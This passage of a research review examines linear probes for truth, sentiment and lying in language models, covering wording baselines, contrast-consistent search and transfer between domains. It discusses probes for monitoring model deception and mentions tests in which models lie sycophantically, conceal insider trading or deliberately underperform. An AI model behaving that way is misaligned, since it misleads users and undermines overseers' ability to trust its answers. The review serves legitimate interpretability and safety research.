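- In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a wording classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes for sycophantic answers in a Gemma model, and within 0.03 to 0.08 in a Llama model.
- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that wording alone had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. For sentiment it reached 0.83, while a probe transferred from another model reached 0.97.

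The sentiment figures matter when a truth probe is tested on reviews, because a probe that relied on sentiment instead of truth could beat the wording-only baseline. Single words convey much of the sentiment, but phrases such as "not bad" require context.

Wording cues can also transfer between datasets. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained a difference-of-means probe to detect rule violations and unsafe text in ten datasets and tested it on an eleventh, holding out each dataset in turn. The probe and a wording classifier both averaged an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.557 for random directions. Their scores differed widely on some datasets. The probe scored 0.783 and the classifier 0.523 on one, while the probe scored 0.549 and the classifier 0.865 on another.

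Conditional probing can help interpret a tie like this. It compares a classifier trained on the wording alone with one trained on both the wording and the activations. If the second is no better, the activations add nothing that the classifier can use.

A probe that clearly outperforms a wording-only classifier on one dataset may not do so on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", which share the same alarming word. The wording-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from another source, the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting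 how harmful a prompt sounded.

### Which control rules out what

Each control in the table addresses a different explanation for a high probe score. The middle column applies when the probe scores well and the control does not. In the last row, it applies when the probe's score stays high after the change.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training labels | The procedure scores above chance with nothing to learn | Memorised words, wording cues and correlated concepts |
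| Give each word one random label | The probe memorised a label for each word | Real features that accompany the concept |
| Shuffle labels within each position | The probe detects only position | Anything else that goes with the label, such as easy questions |
| Probe an untrained copy of the model | The score needs nothing the model learned in training | The model learned a different concept that predicts the label |
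| Score random directions | Almost any direction would do as well | Wording cues and correlated concepts |
| Train and transfer a wording-only classifier | Cues that this classifier can find | Cues that need context, and correlated concepts |
| Train and test on a crossed design | Correlation between the two concepts' labels | Correlation with a third concept |

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran three controls: shuffled labels, a wording classifier, and a random compression of each activation to 64 numbers. The compression measures how much of the information survives, but it doesn't identify which concept the probe has found.

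Only the crossed design deals directly with correlated concepts. Sadhu and colleagues built one by pairing two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicted whether there was a violation. Their probe and the other fast detectors failed on it. On the original data, these detectors had been just as accurate when the rule was deleted or replaced, so they had been classifying the scenario alone.

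### A control task for cross-concept transfer

Hewitt and Liang's control task would be of little use for a truth probe tested on sentiment. Random labels on the truth sentences have no relation to the sentiment of the reviews, so the control probe would average about 0.5 however much it had memorised. A more useful control would keep the wording cues and randomise everything else, much as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with position:

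1. Train a wording-only classifier on the truth labels, and score each sentence with a version that did not train on it.
2. Sort the sentences by this score into ten groups, and shuffle the truth labels within each group. Sentences that sound true will still mostly have the label "true", but nothing beyond the wording will predict the label.
3. Train a control probe on the shuffled labels, using the same layer, token position and method as for the real probe.
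4. Score both probes against the real sentiment labels, and average the control's AUROC over 100 shuffles.
5. Subtract the control's AUROC from the real probe's. The result could be called transfer selectivity.

In a hypothetical example, half the sentences in each dataset contain the word "never". In the truth data, 70% of the sentences with "never" are false and 70% of those without it are true. In the sentiment data, 80% of the reviews with "never" are negative and 80% of those without it are positive. A truth probe that detects only this word would have an AUROC of 0.80 on sentiment. With ordinary shuffling, the control would score about 0.5, so the probe would appear to have a transfer selectivity of about 0.30. The new control would also learn to detect "never" and score about 0.80, so the transfer selectivity would be roughly zero.

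This control doesn't detect a probe that responds to a third concept, such as formality, in a way that depends on context. To check for that, one can train probes on several unrelated properties of the same sentences and score them all on sentiment. Tsatsos did something similar when he measured how much a model's harmfulness direction moved after further training. He compared it with 38 directions based on other labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How" or was longer than the median.

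For the crossed sentences about spaceflight, illness and wildlife, the unrelated properties could be subject area, sentence length and whether the sentence names a person or place. Each property would need to be balanced against truth and sentiment. A truth probe's score of 0.70 on sentiment would be unremarkable if probes trained on these properties often scored 0.70 or 0.30 on it. These probes are a stricter comparison than random directions because they follow differences that the model represents.

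## Truth probes trained without labels on movie reviews

The truth probes described so far were trained on human labels, so they could have learned people's mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. They hoped it would reveal what a model represents as true even when its output is false and people can't tell. Film and product reviews were among the main test materials, so the results look like evidence about truth and sentiment. Later work found that CCS often picks up a concept other than truth.

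### Consistency instead of labels

CCS relies on the rule that two opposite answers can't both be right. It has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer. For example, "Is the sentiment of 'I loved this movie.' positive or negative?" ends with "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. The two texts form a contrast pair.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text.
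3. Normalise the activations. Subtract the average of all the texts ending in "positive" from each of those texts, and do the same for "negative". Without this step, the main difference within a pair would be the final word itself.
4. Train a linear probe whose output, p, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the probability that a text is true.

If p₁ and p₂ are the outputs for the two texts in a pair, training minimizes the average of

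loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 meet this condition without favoring either answer, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes pairs in which neither probability is near zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a total loss of 0.25.

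Training doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result, so no accuracy could fall below 50%.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, putting correct answers before the question affected the models similarly, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate falsehoods.

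### When the right answer is the sentiment

Two of the ten datasets, IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews, ask whether a review is positive or negative. Two short reviews show the complication:

| Review | Answer added | Is the answer true? | Right answer for this review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I loved this movie. | positive | Yes | positive |
| I loved this movie. | negative | No | positive |
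| I hated this movie. | positive | No | negative |
| I hated this movie. | negative | Yes | negative |

Truth and the review's sentiment are independent across the four texts. But CCS gives one answer per review, and the right answer is always the review's sentiment, so its accuracy on truth equals its accuracy on sentiment.

CCS didn't necessarily find an ordinary sentiment direction. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so a probe that tracked only the review's sentiment would give them equal scores and have a high consistency loss. The probe has to track a feature that changes with the answer, such as whether the answer fits the review. That feature could be truth or the probability of the final word.

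Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on the others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is some evidence that the model represents the correctness of an answer similarly across tasks. It doesn't test whether the model separates truth from sentiment, because a truth probe should sort these reviews by sentiment, and we would expect a high score either way. Keeping the better of the two scorings would also turn a reversed result of 20% into 80%.

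To separate the truth and sentiment labels, half the questions could be "Is this review positive?" and half "Is this review negative?", with "yes" and "no" as the answers. "Yes" would then be right for equal numbers of good and bad reviews, as in the crossed sentences described earlier. A probe that took "yes" to mean "good review" would get 50% accuracy.

### Any yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss

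Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether a review mentions a dog. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe outputs h for the first text in each pair and 1 − h for the second. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

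confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The loss can't be negative, so this dog detector does as well on it as a perfect truth probe.

The theorem shows that such a probe exists as a mathematical function. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that a linear probe can compute the function from the activations, or that training would find it. Which feature CCS learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, so researchers need experiments to identify it.

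### Banana, Shed and Alice

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half the IMDB prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They used layer 30 of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points. They also ran two simpler label-free methods on the differences between the activations in each pair. One used the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and the other sorted the differences into two clusters.

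All three methods classified sentiment well with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. The two simpler methods separated Banana from Shed instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Burns and colleagues would have kept only the lowest-loss probe out of ten, so their procedure was less unpredictable than the spread across starting points suggests. But that doesn't explain why the simpler methods failed too.

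The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. Results were similar in T5-11B, an older Google model, but a version trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

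Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probes may have detected whether the final word repeated the word in Alice's opinion, which is a simpler explanation than their having found a representation of her beliefs. A third experiment avoided this problem by implying Alice's view without stating it. She answered example questions about the topics of texts, but gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, while the simpler methods mostly gave the correct one.

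The model still represented sentiment in the first two experiments. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations along their three main directions, the points split first by the added word or by Alice's opinion, and then by the review's sentiment within each group. Logistic regression trained with labels also still worked well. So if a probe trained without labels scores at chance on sentiment, it may have learned a more prominent feature instead.

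### Why prominence matters so much

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) found that the contrast pairs contributed more to the method's success than its loss function did. CCS averaged 71.1% accuracy in their tests, compared with 73.1% for the top principal component and 63.9% for random directions. The random directions beat 50% partly because each was scored in whichever orientation gave higher accuracy. The probe's outputs were also unreliable as probabilities. In one model, outputs clustered around 0.5 were 97.8% accurate, while outputs farther from 0.5, taken from another part of the same model, were 52.3% accurate.

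The confidence loss explains much of the preference for prominent features. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the loss in turn, using Llama 2 7B. On IMDB, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 81%, and the consistency loss alone 60%. A probe needs large scores to produce outputs near 0 or 1, and these are easiest to get along directions where the activations vary a lot. The consistency loss alone can lead to a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Every output is then close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 even though the probe barely distinguishes the inputs.

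### Normalising similar prompts together

It may seem odd that "Banana" could distract CCS at all, since the word appears in both texts of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the model also represents *combinations* of the added word and the answer. Suppose the texts have these invented positions along some direction:

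| Added word | Ends in "positive" | Ends in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | −5 |
| Shed | 3 | −3 |

The column averages are 4 and −4. Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for Banana, and −1 and 1 for Shed. The two texts in each pair now have opposite scores, as the consistency loss requires, but the signs depend only on the added word.

Cluster-Norm normalises the Banana and Shed prompts separately, which leaves zeros everywhere in this example. It doesn't require knowing the words in advance. It averages the two activations in each pair, groups similar averages with a clustering algorithm, and then applies the usual normalisation within each group. Laurito and colleagues cluster the averages because averaging should keep what the two texts share and cancel the difference between a true answer and a false one.

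They tested the method on Mistral 7B, using pairs of random words in the first experiment and Alice's stated opinion in the second. These are the accuracies on the reviews' real sentiment:

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
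| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The repair clearly helps with random words, but it did almost nothing for the top principal component when the distraction was Alice's opinion. The distractions were also weaker than in the original study. When Alice's dislike of companies was only implied, CCS did well even without the repair, so that experiment couldn't show whether the repair helps. Laurito and colleagues think CCS did well because Mistral is much smaller than Chinchilla and represents her opinion less prominently. Mistral's answers about companies did follow Alice's opinion, and their accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.39, so the probes were more reliable than the model's output here.

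Cluster-Norm also doesn't separate the model's knowledge from what it attributes to a character. On a set of true and false claims, CCS averaged 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With Cluster-Norm, the figures were 0.65 and 0.76.

Reviews carry a further risk because the two texts in a pair share the sentiment that determines the right answer. If the algorithm put the positive reviews in a group of their own, every text in it ending in "positive" would be true and every one ending in "negative" would be false. Subtracting the two averages would then also remove the difference between true and false. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the pair averages hold no information about the right answer. The gains in the table suggest that the groups didn't follow sentiment closely in Mistral, but they might in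 another model.

### Sentiment as the distraction

The most direct evidence that a label-free truth probe can pick up sentiment comes from COPA, a dataset about cause and effect rather than sentiment. Each question involves choosing which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS averaged only 59% on COPA in Schouten and Bloem's tests. They replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly the two texts in a pair differ in opposite ways.

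The top direction seemed to track whether the chosen event was pleasant. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", it gave a high score to "His guests went hungry" and a low one to "His guests were gracious". The second direction picked the more plausible event 70% of the time. Each text ended with only "choice 1" or "choice 2", so the model must have connected the choice with the event it referred to. Schouten and Bloem identified sentiment by reading the examples with the most extreme scores. The sentiment interpretation is plausible, but they did not measure transfer by testing the direction against sentiment labels.

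Researchers still build on CCS, as in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), but newer label-free methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels the model can easily predict from one another. On a task where the correct poem was the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

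Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared many of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Adding a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while changing the tense of a solution usually made a difference of less than two. When the question was whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Trying Cluster-Norm on some of the datasets didn't change the researchers' conclusions.

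One of the probes that followed political leaning was trained on truth labels, but only for "larger than" comparisons. This is close to a cross-concept transfer test, with politics in place of sentiment. However, the earlier experiments with "smaller than" sentences showed that such a probe may have learned which number is larger instead of truth, so its failure doesn't show that the model confuses truth with politics.

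## Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Most of the truth probes described so far classified sentences that the model had not written itself. A monitor would often have to classify a model's own answers, and for those the evidence for a single truth direction is weaker. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets on general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers then trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset, using the activation at the end of the answer, and tested it on the other six.

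Probes trained on three of the general-knowledge datasets worked on each other's data. Most other pairs did much worse, and the biology and maths probes were the most isolated. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues loosely describe as nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in Qwen 2.5 7B's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

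They also trained sparse probes, in which a penalty sets most of the weights to zero. For most pairs of datasets, the components with nonzero weights overlapped by less than 15%. This is weak evidence that the datasets use different directions. When several components carry the same information, a sparse probe can work with only one of them, and which one may differ each time a probe is trained.

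Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem. Training on all seven worked about as well as adding up the weights of the seven separate probes. Azizian and colleagues interpret this as further evidence of orthogonality, since overlapping probes should interfere with each other. But adding two identical probes doubles every weight and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the sum could work whether the directions are identical or perpendicular.

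The poor transfer itself is harder to dismiss, and it causes practical problems. Azizian and colleagues tried to set thresholds that would accept fewer than 30% of wrong answers on a new task. The most cautious method accepted 9% of them, but it also accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also found nearly independent directions for correct answers to science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. But the direction from the science questions still beat the models' own probabilities on the misconception questions by 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

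Ying and colleagues argue that findings like these can be reconciled with the broad transfer that Marks and Tegmark found. Their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis" is that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers to other domains depends on that mixture.

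### Five types of true statement

To test the hypothesis, Ying and colleagues built a dataset with five types of truth:

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
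| Ethical | "This is not wrong", about telling a jury the correct information | "This is wrong", about the same action |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for the first four types, about 1,200 in each. It wrote true claims, then made them false by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. Ying and colleagues removed poor examples by hand. Each of these claims appears as an assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing collection of everyday actions.

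If some false claims made this way contain "not" and few true ones do, a probe could transfer among all four sets by detecting "not" instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark avoided this flaw by including true negated statements. The cue can't explain transfer to the ethical examples, where "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong" are each true of some actions. For the other four types, transferring a wording-only classifier in the same way would show how much of the score the cue explains.

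### Lying to please, and lying by telling the truth

The first lying dataset covers sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions in science, technology and mathematics. Each pair of examples takes three steps:

1. Ask the model a question with no other information, and record its answer, say (A).
2. Ask again, adding a biography of an expert who believes the answer is (D). If the model switches to (D), the reply counts as a lie.
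3. Ask again with the same biography, but with the expert preferring (A). If the model answers (A), the reply counts as honest.

Llama 3.3 70B switched 8.5% of the time. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. But it could tell them apart by detecting that the user is wrong, which isn't quite the same as detecting that the model is lying.

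The second dataset puts ordinary true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user now expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the *true* ones as lies and call this expectation-inverted lying. The dataset is meant to separate literal truth from doing what the user expects, since the two coincide in almost every other dataset.

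They also included three existing tests in which a model has a reason to deceive: concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming, and playing a dishonest role.

They used Llama 3.3 70B for the main experiments and trained logistic regression probes on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply. They chose this combination because it gave the best transfer among the five truth types. This choice slightly inflates the scores among those types, and another layer might have transferred better to lying. In smaller models, where they tested every layer, transfer between the truth types and sycophancy usually peaked once in the middle layers and again near the end.

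### Good transfer among the types of truth, poor transfer to lying

Every probe scored above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset. The scores on other datasets varied much more:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
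| All datasets together | Each dataset | about as good as the best single probe |

Probes trained on one of the five truth types also transferred to some of the three deception tests, but not equally well to all of them.

The score of 0.28 is evidence that something is shared. The expectation-inverted probe learned to give true statements low scores because they counted as lies in its training data. On ordinary statements, it ranked the false one above the true one in about 72% of pairs, as we would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed. If it had learned only that, its score would have been close to 0.

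To fit its labels, the joint probe has to give true statements high scores in ordinary replies and low scores after the instruction to pretend. A direction that does both must respond to the combination of truth and context, not to literal truth alone, much as the polarity-sensitive direction responded to the combination of truth and negation. "Honesty" or "saying what the user expects" might be a better name for what it tracks.

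### How a probe can miss a shared direction

Two domains can share a truth direction even when the transfer score between them is poor. Suppose, for example, that truth in domain A affects two components of the activation. The averages for true and false statements differ by 4 in the first component, which every domain shares, and by 40 in the second, which matters only in domain A. Domain B has the shared component and another of its own. The noise in every component has a variance of 1.

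A difference-of-means probe trained on domain A has a weight of 4 on the shared component and 40 on A's own. In domain B, truth affects only the shared component, so the gap is 4 × 4 = 16. The scatter is √(4² + 40²) = 40.2, because the noise in A's component still contributes to the score. The separation is therefore 0.40 and the AUROC 0.61. A probe that used only the shared component would have a separation of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998 in both domains, but nothing in the training data favors it over the first probe.

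Training on more domains helps because each domain's own component matters in only one of them, so its average gap shrinks, while the gap in the shared component stays at 4. These are the AUROCs on a *new* domain:

| Number of training domains | With a shared component | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The joint probe would be almost perfect in every row on its training domains, even without a shared component, because it would combine the separate components. Azizian and colleagues similarly got good results by summing separate probes.

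This weakens Ying and colleagues' main argument for a general direction. Their joint probe shows that one direction can sort true from false in every dataset, but that direction could be a combination of specific ones rather than a common representation of truth. The probe's accuracy on a domain left out of its training would be better evidence.

The results of such tests are mixed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested, by 23 to 42 percentage points in three of them. Ying and colleagues also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. These results suggest a shared component.

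A shared component could still exist despite the failure that Azizian and colleagues saw after training on six tasks. In the example above, training on six domains gives 0.75 on a new one, still far below what a probe trained on that new domain would reach. But any shared component can't have been very strong in their data, or six tasks would have been enough.

Whether two domains share much also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compared models giving in on a fact with models giving in on a matter of opinion:

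| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Llama shows the same pattern as the truth and lying datasets, with poor transfer between the two but good results from joint training. Gemma doesn't show this pattern. The researchers controlled for topic and conversation length, but acknowledge that other unintended differences in the data probably remain and could account for some of the contrast.

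### Why plain cosine is misleading

Most pairs of probes trained on different types of truth had plain cosines near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to dimensions along which the test activations vary a lot.

For example, suppose activations have two components, with variances of 100 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a plain cosine of 0, so they look unrelated. But the second component barely varies, so it hardly affects either score. The two probes therefore rank examples almost identically, and their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.9998.

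Across the pairs of datasets, a straight line based on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.98), while one based on the plain cosine explained 56%. In a follow-up by Ying and colleagues, the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including some on gender and sentiment. The plain cosine explained as little as 6%.

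This is a good reason to distrust claims, based on the plain cosine, that truth directions are orthogonal. Azizian and colleagues found that their cosines explained only 35% of the variation in transfer. However, the better measure doesn't change their low transfer scores, which came from testing the probes directly.

An R² of 0.98 is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the close relationship follows largely from the mathematics derived earlier. Researchers also can't use the cosine to forecast transfer to an unlabelled domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from that domain. With those examples, they could measure the transfer score directly.

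### Base models and chat models

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to produce a chat model that follows instructions and holds conversations. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages using probes trained on all the truth types except ethical. On sycophantic lying, these probes scored 0.74 in both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The probe directions were also more similar in the base models.

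Ying and colleagues conclude that the further training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The first conclusion has reasonable support in the Llama models, but in the Qwen models the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large weights. The link with behaviour is more speculative, because they didn't change the directions and measure whether the models became more or less sycophantic.

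Post-training probably didn't change the representation of plain facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a truth direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could flip the chat version's true-or-false answers about as well as the chat version's own direction could.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and ordinary falsehood are not so separate. Pandey trained probes to tell whether a user had given a right or wrong answer to a trivia question, then tested them on plain true and false statements. The AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, the small Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

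Pandey attributes the earlier failure to overfitting, arguing that probes trained on full activations pick up features of one task, while differences of means capture what the tasks share. This doesn't fit the experiment, because the paper describes Pandey's own probes as logistic regressions on full activations. Differences between the two experiments are a more plausible cause. Pandey's probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied, while Ying and colleagues averaged over the reply. The questions also differed. A model can recall the name that answers a trivia question, but whether "(D)" is the wrong answer to a physics problem depends on a calculation.

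*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* showed that truth probes transfer less well when a statement takes several steps to check, so they may have failed here partly because the questions were hard. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the base models did better on sycophancy. A simple control would be to test the truth probes on right and wrong answers to the same questions, with no expert's opinion in the prompt. If they still scored about 0.55, the failure would have little to do with sycophancy.

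### Removing the general directions first

Transfer scores can't show how many truth directions a model has, because each probe finds only one. Ying and colleagues therefore followed up with two kinds of erasure experiment. The first, which they call Stratified INLP, removes directions one at a time:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together.
2. Remove its direction from the activations, so that they no longer vary along it.
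3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Each new direction is perpendicular to those before it.
4. Do the same for groups of related domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional types, to remove the directions that only those domains share.
5. Train probes on each domain separately, using what is left.

The first general direction, from step 1, was accurate in every domain, from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. The next few directions, from step 3, also did well in every domain. The directions from step 5 were accurate in their own domain but mostly near chance in the others.

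The near-chance transfer in step 5 is mostly a result of the procedure, which keeps removing shared directions until few are left. The more informative result is that probes can still detect truth within each domain afterwards. The remaining directions could represent truth specific to each domain, but they could also reflect quirks of the data. If Gemini tends to make false claims about fiction by swapping in a character from another story, a probe could learn to detect that habit, and it would work only on fiction. The paper also gives different numbers of removed directions, 14 in the main text and 21 or 22 in the appendix, which makes it hard to judge how specific the remaining ones are.

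### Erasing one type of truth at a time

The second experiment uses LEACE, a method that changes the activations just enough that no linear probe can recover a chosen concept. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth, such as empirical truth, and trained new probes on the changed activations, one for each of the other domains. They then tested every probe on every domain.

Two of the results were close to inevitable. First, scores on the erased type fell to about 0.5, because LEACE makes the average activations of that type's true and false statements identical, so every linear probe gives both groups the same average score. Second, the other domains stayed easy to read with their own probes, because LEACE changes the activations along only one dimension for a true-or-false label, and well-separated domains usually remain readable without it.

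Surprisingly, the erasure also affected transfer between domains that had *not* been erased. Some probes that had worked almost everywhere now worked in some of these domains and failed completely in others. Where transfer failed, it must have depended on something that both domains shared with the erased type. The pairs that still worked must have shared something else. Neither a single truth direction common to all domains nor a separate direction for each would produce this pattern.

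Ying and colleagues then fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts, each shared by a particular set of domains. The largest parts were shared by three to six domains. They call this a mathematical validation of their hypothesis, but that claim is too strong, because the fitting method favours sharing wherever the scores allow it. The method penalizes the total size of the parts, and a part shared by five domains counts only once, whereas five separate parts count five times.

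The hypothesis is also easier to confirm than to refute. With thousands of dimensions and often only about a thousand examples per domain, we would expect some direction to work across all the training data and others to work in only one domain. The selective failures after erasure are better evidence, because that result could easily have been different. Both erasure methods deal only with what linear probes can read, so neither would detect a nonlinear representation of truth.

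### Steering with general and specific directions

Finally, Ying and colleagues tested whether these directions affect a model's output. For each of 1,024 factual questions with verified answers, they compared the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model assigned to the correct answer and to a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the model's activations at layer 15 and measured the change.

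Most of the 14 domain-specific directions helped, raising the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by an average of 0.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. For two equally probable answers, these changes would move the correct one from 50% to about 51% and 48% respectively. The effects were larger, about 0.10 up or down, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and almost absent when it favoured the wrong one. The specific directions therefore made the model slightly more confident when it was already right, without correcting its mistakes.

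The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering, possibly because each is a sum of specific directions and only the specific directions influence the output. That would fit the earlier point that a joint probe can succeed without a shared representation.

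The effects are so small that the ranking may not hold in other settings. The test used only factual questions, and most of the specific directions came from facts, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. The order might be reversed on questions where a user presses for a wrong answer. Measuring how much a random direction of the same length changes the ratio would also help, because any small disturbance might produce an average shift of 0.05.

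## Lie detectors and the cues they respond to

Probes trained on plain true and false statements did little better than chance on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Many researchers instead train lie detectors on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. But a deceptive reply usually differs from an honest one in other ways too. The model may be playing a character, following an unusual instruction or giving the answer someone expects, and a probe can learn to detect any of these.

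### Truth labels and honesty labels

The labels in a dataset of true and false statements depend only on the facts, but a label for lying must also depend on the model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, that a model lies when it makes a false statement it believes to be false, so a model that repeats a mistake from its training data isn't lying.

A model's beliefs are hard to observe, so many lie detectors are trained on instruction pairs. The same statement appears twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe can be trained without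 any lies. It reads "The blue whale is the", for example, but not the words that make the statement true or false.

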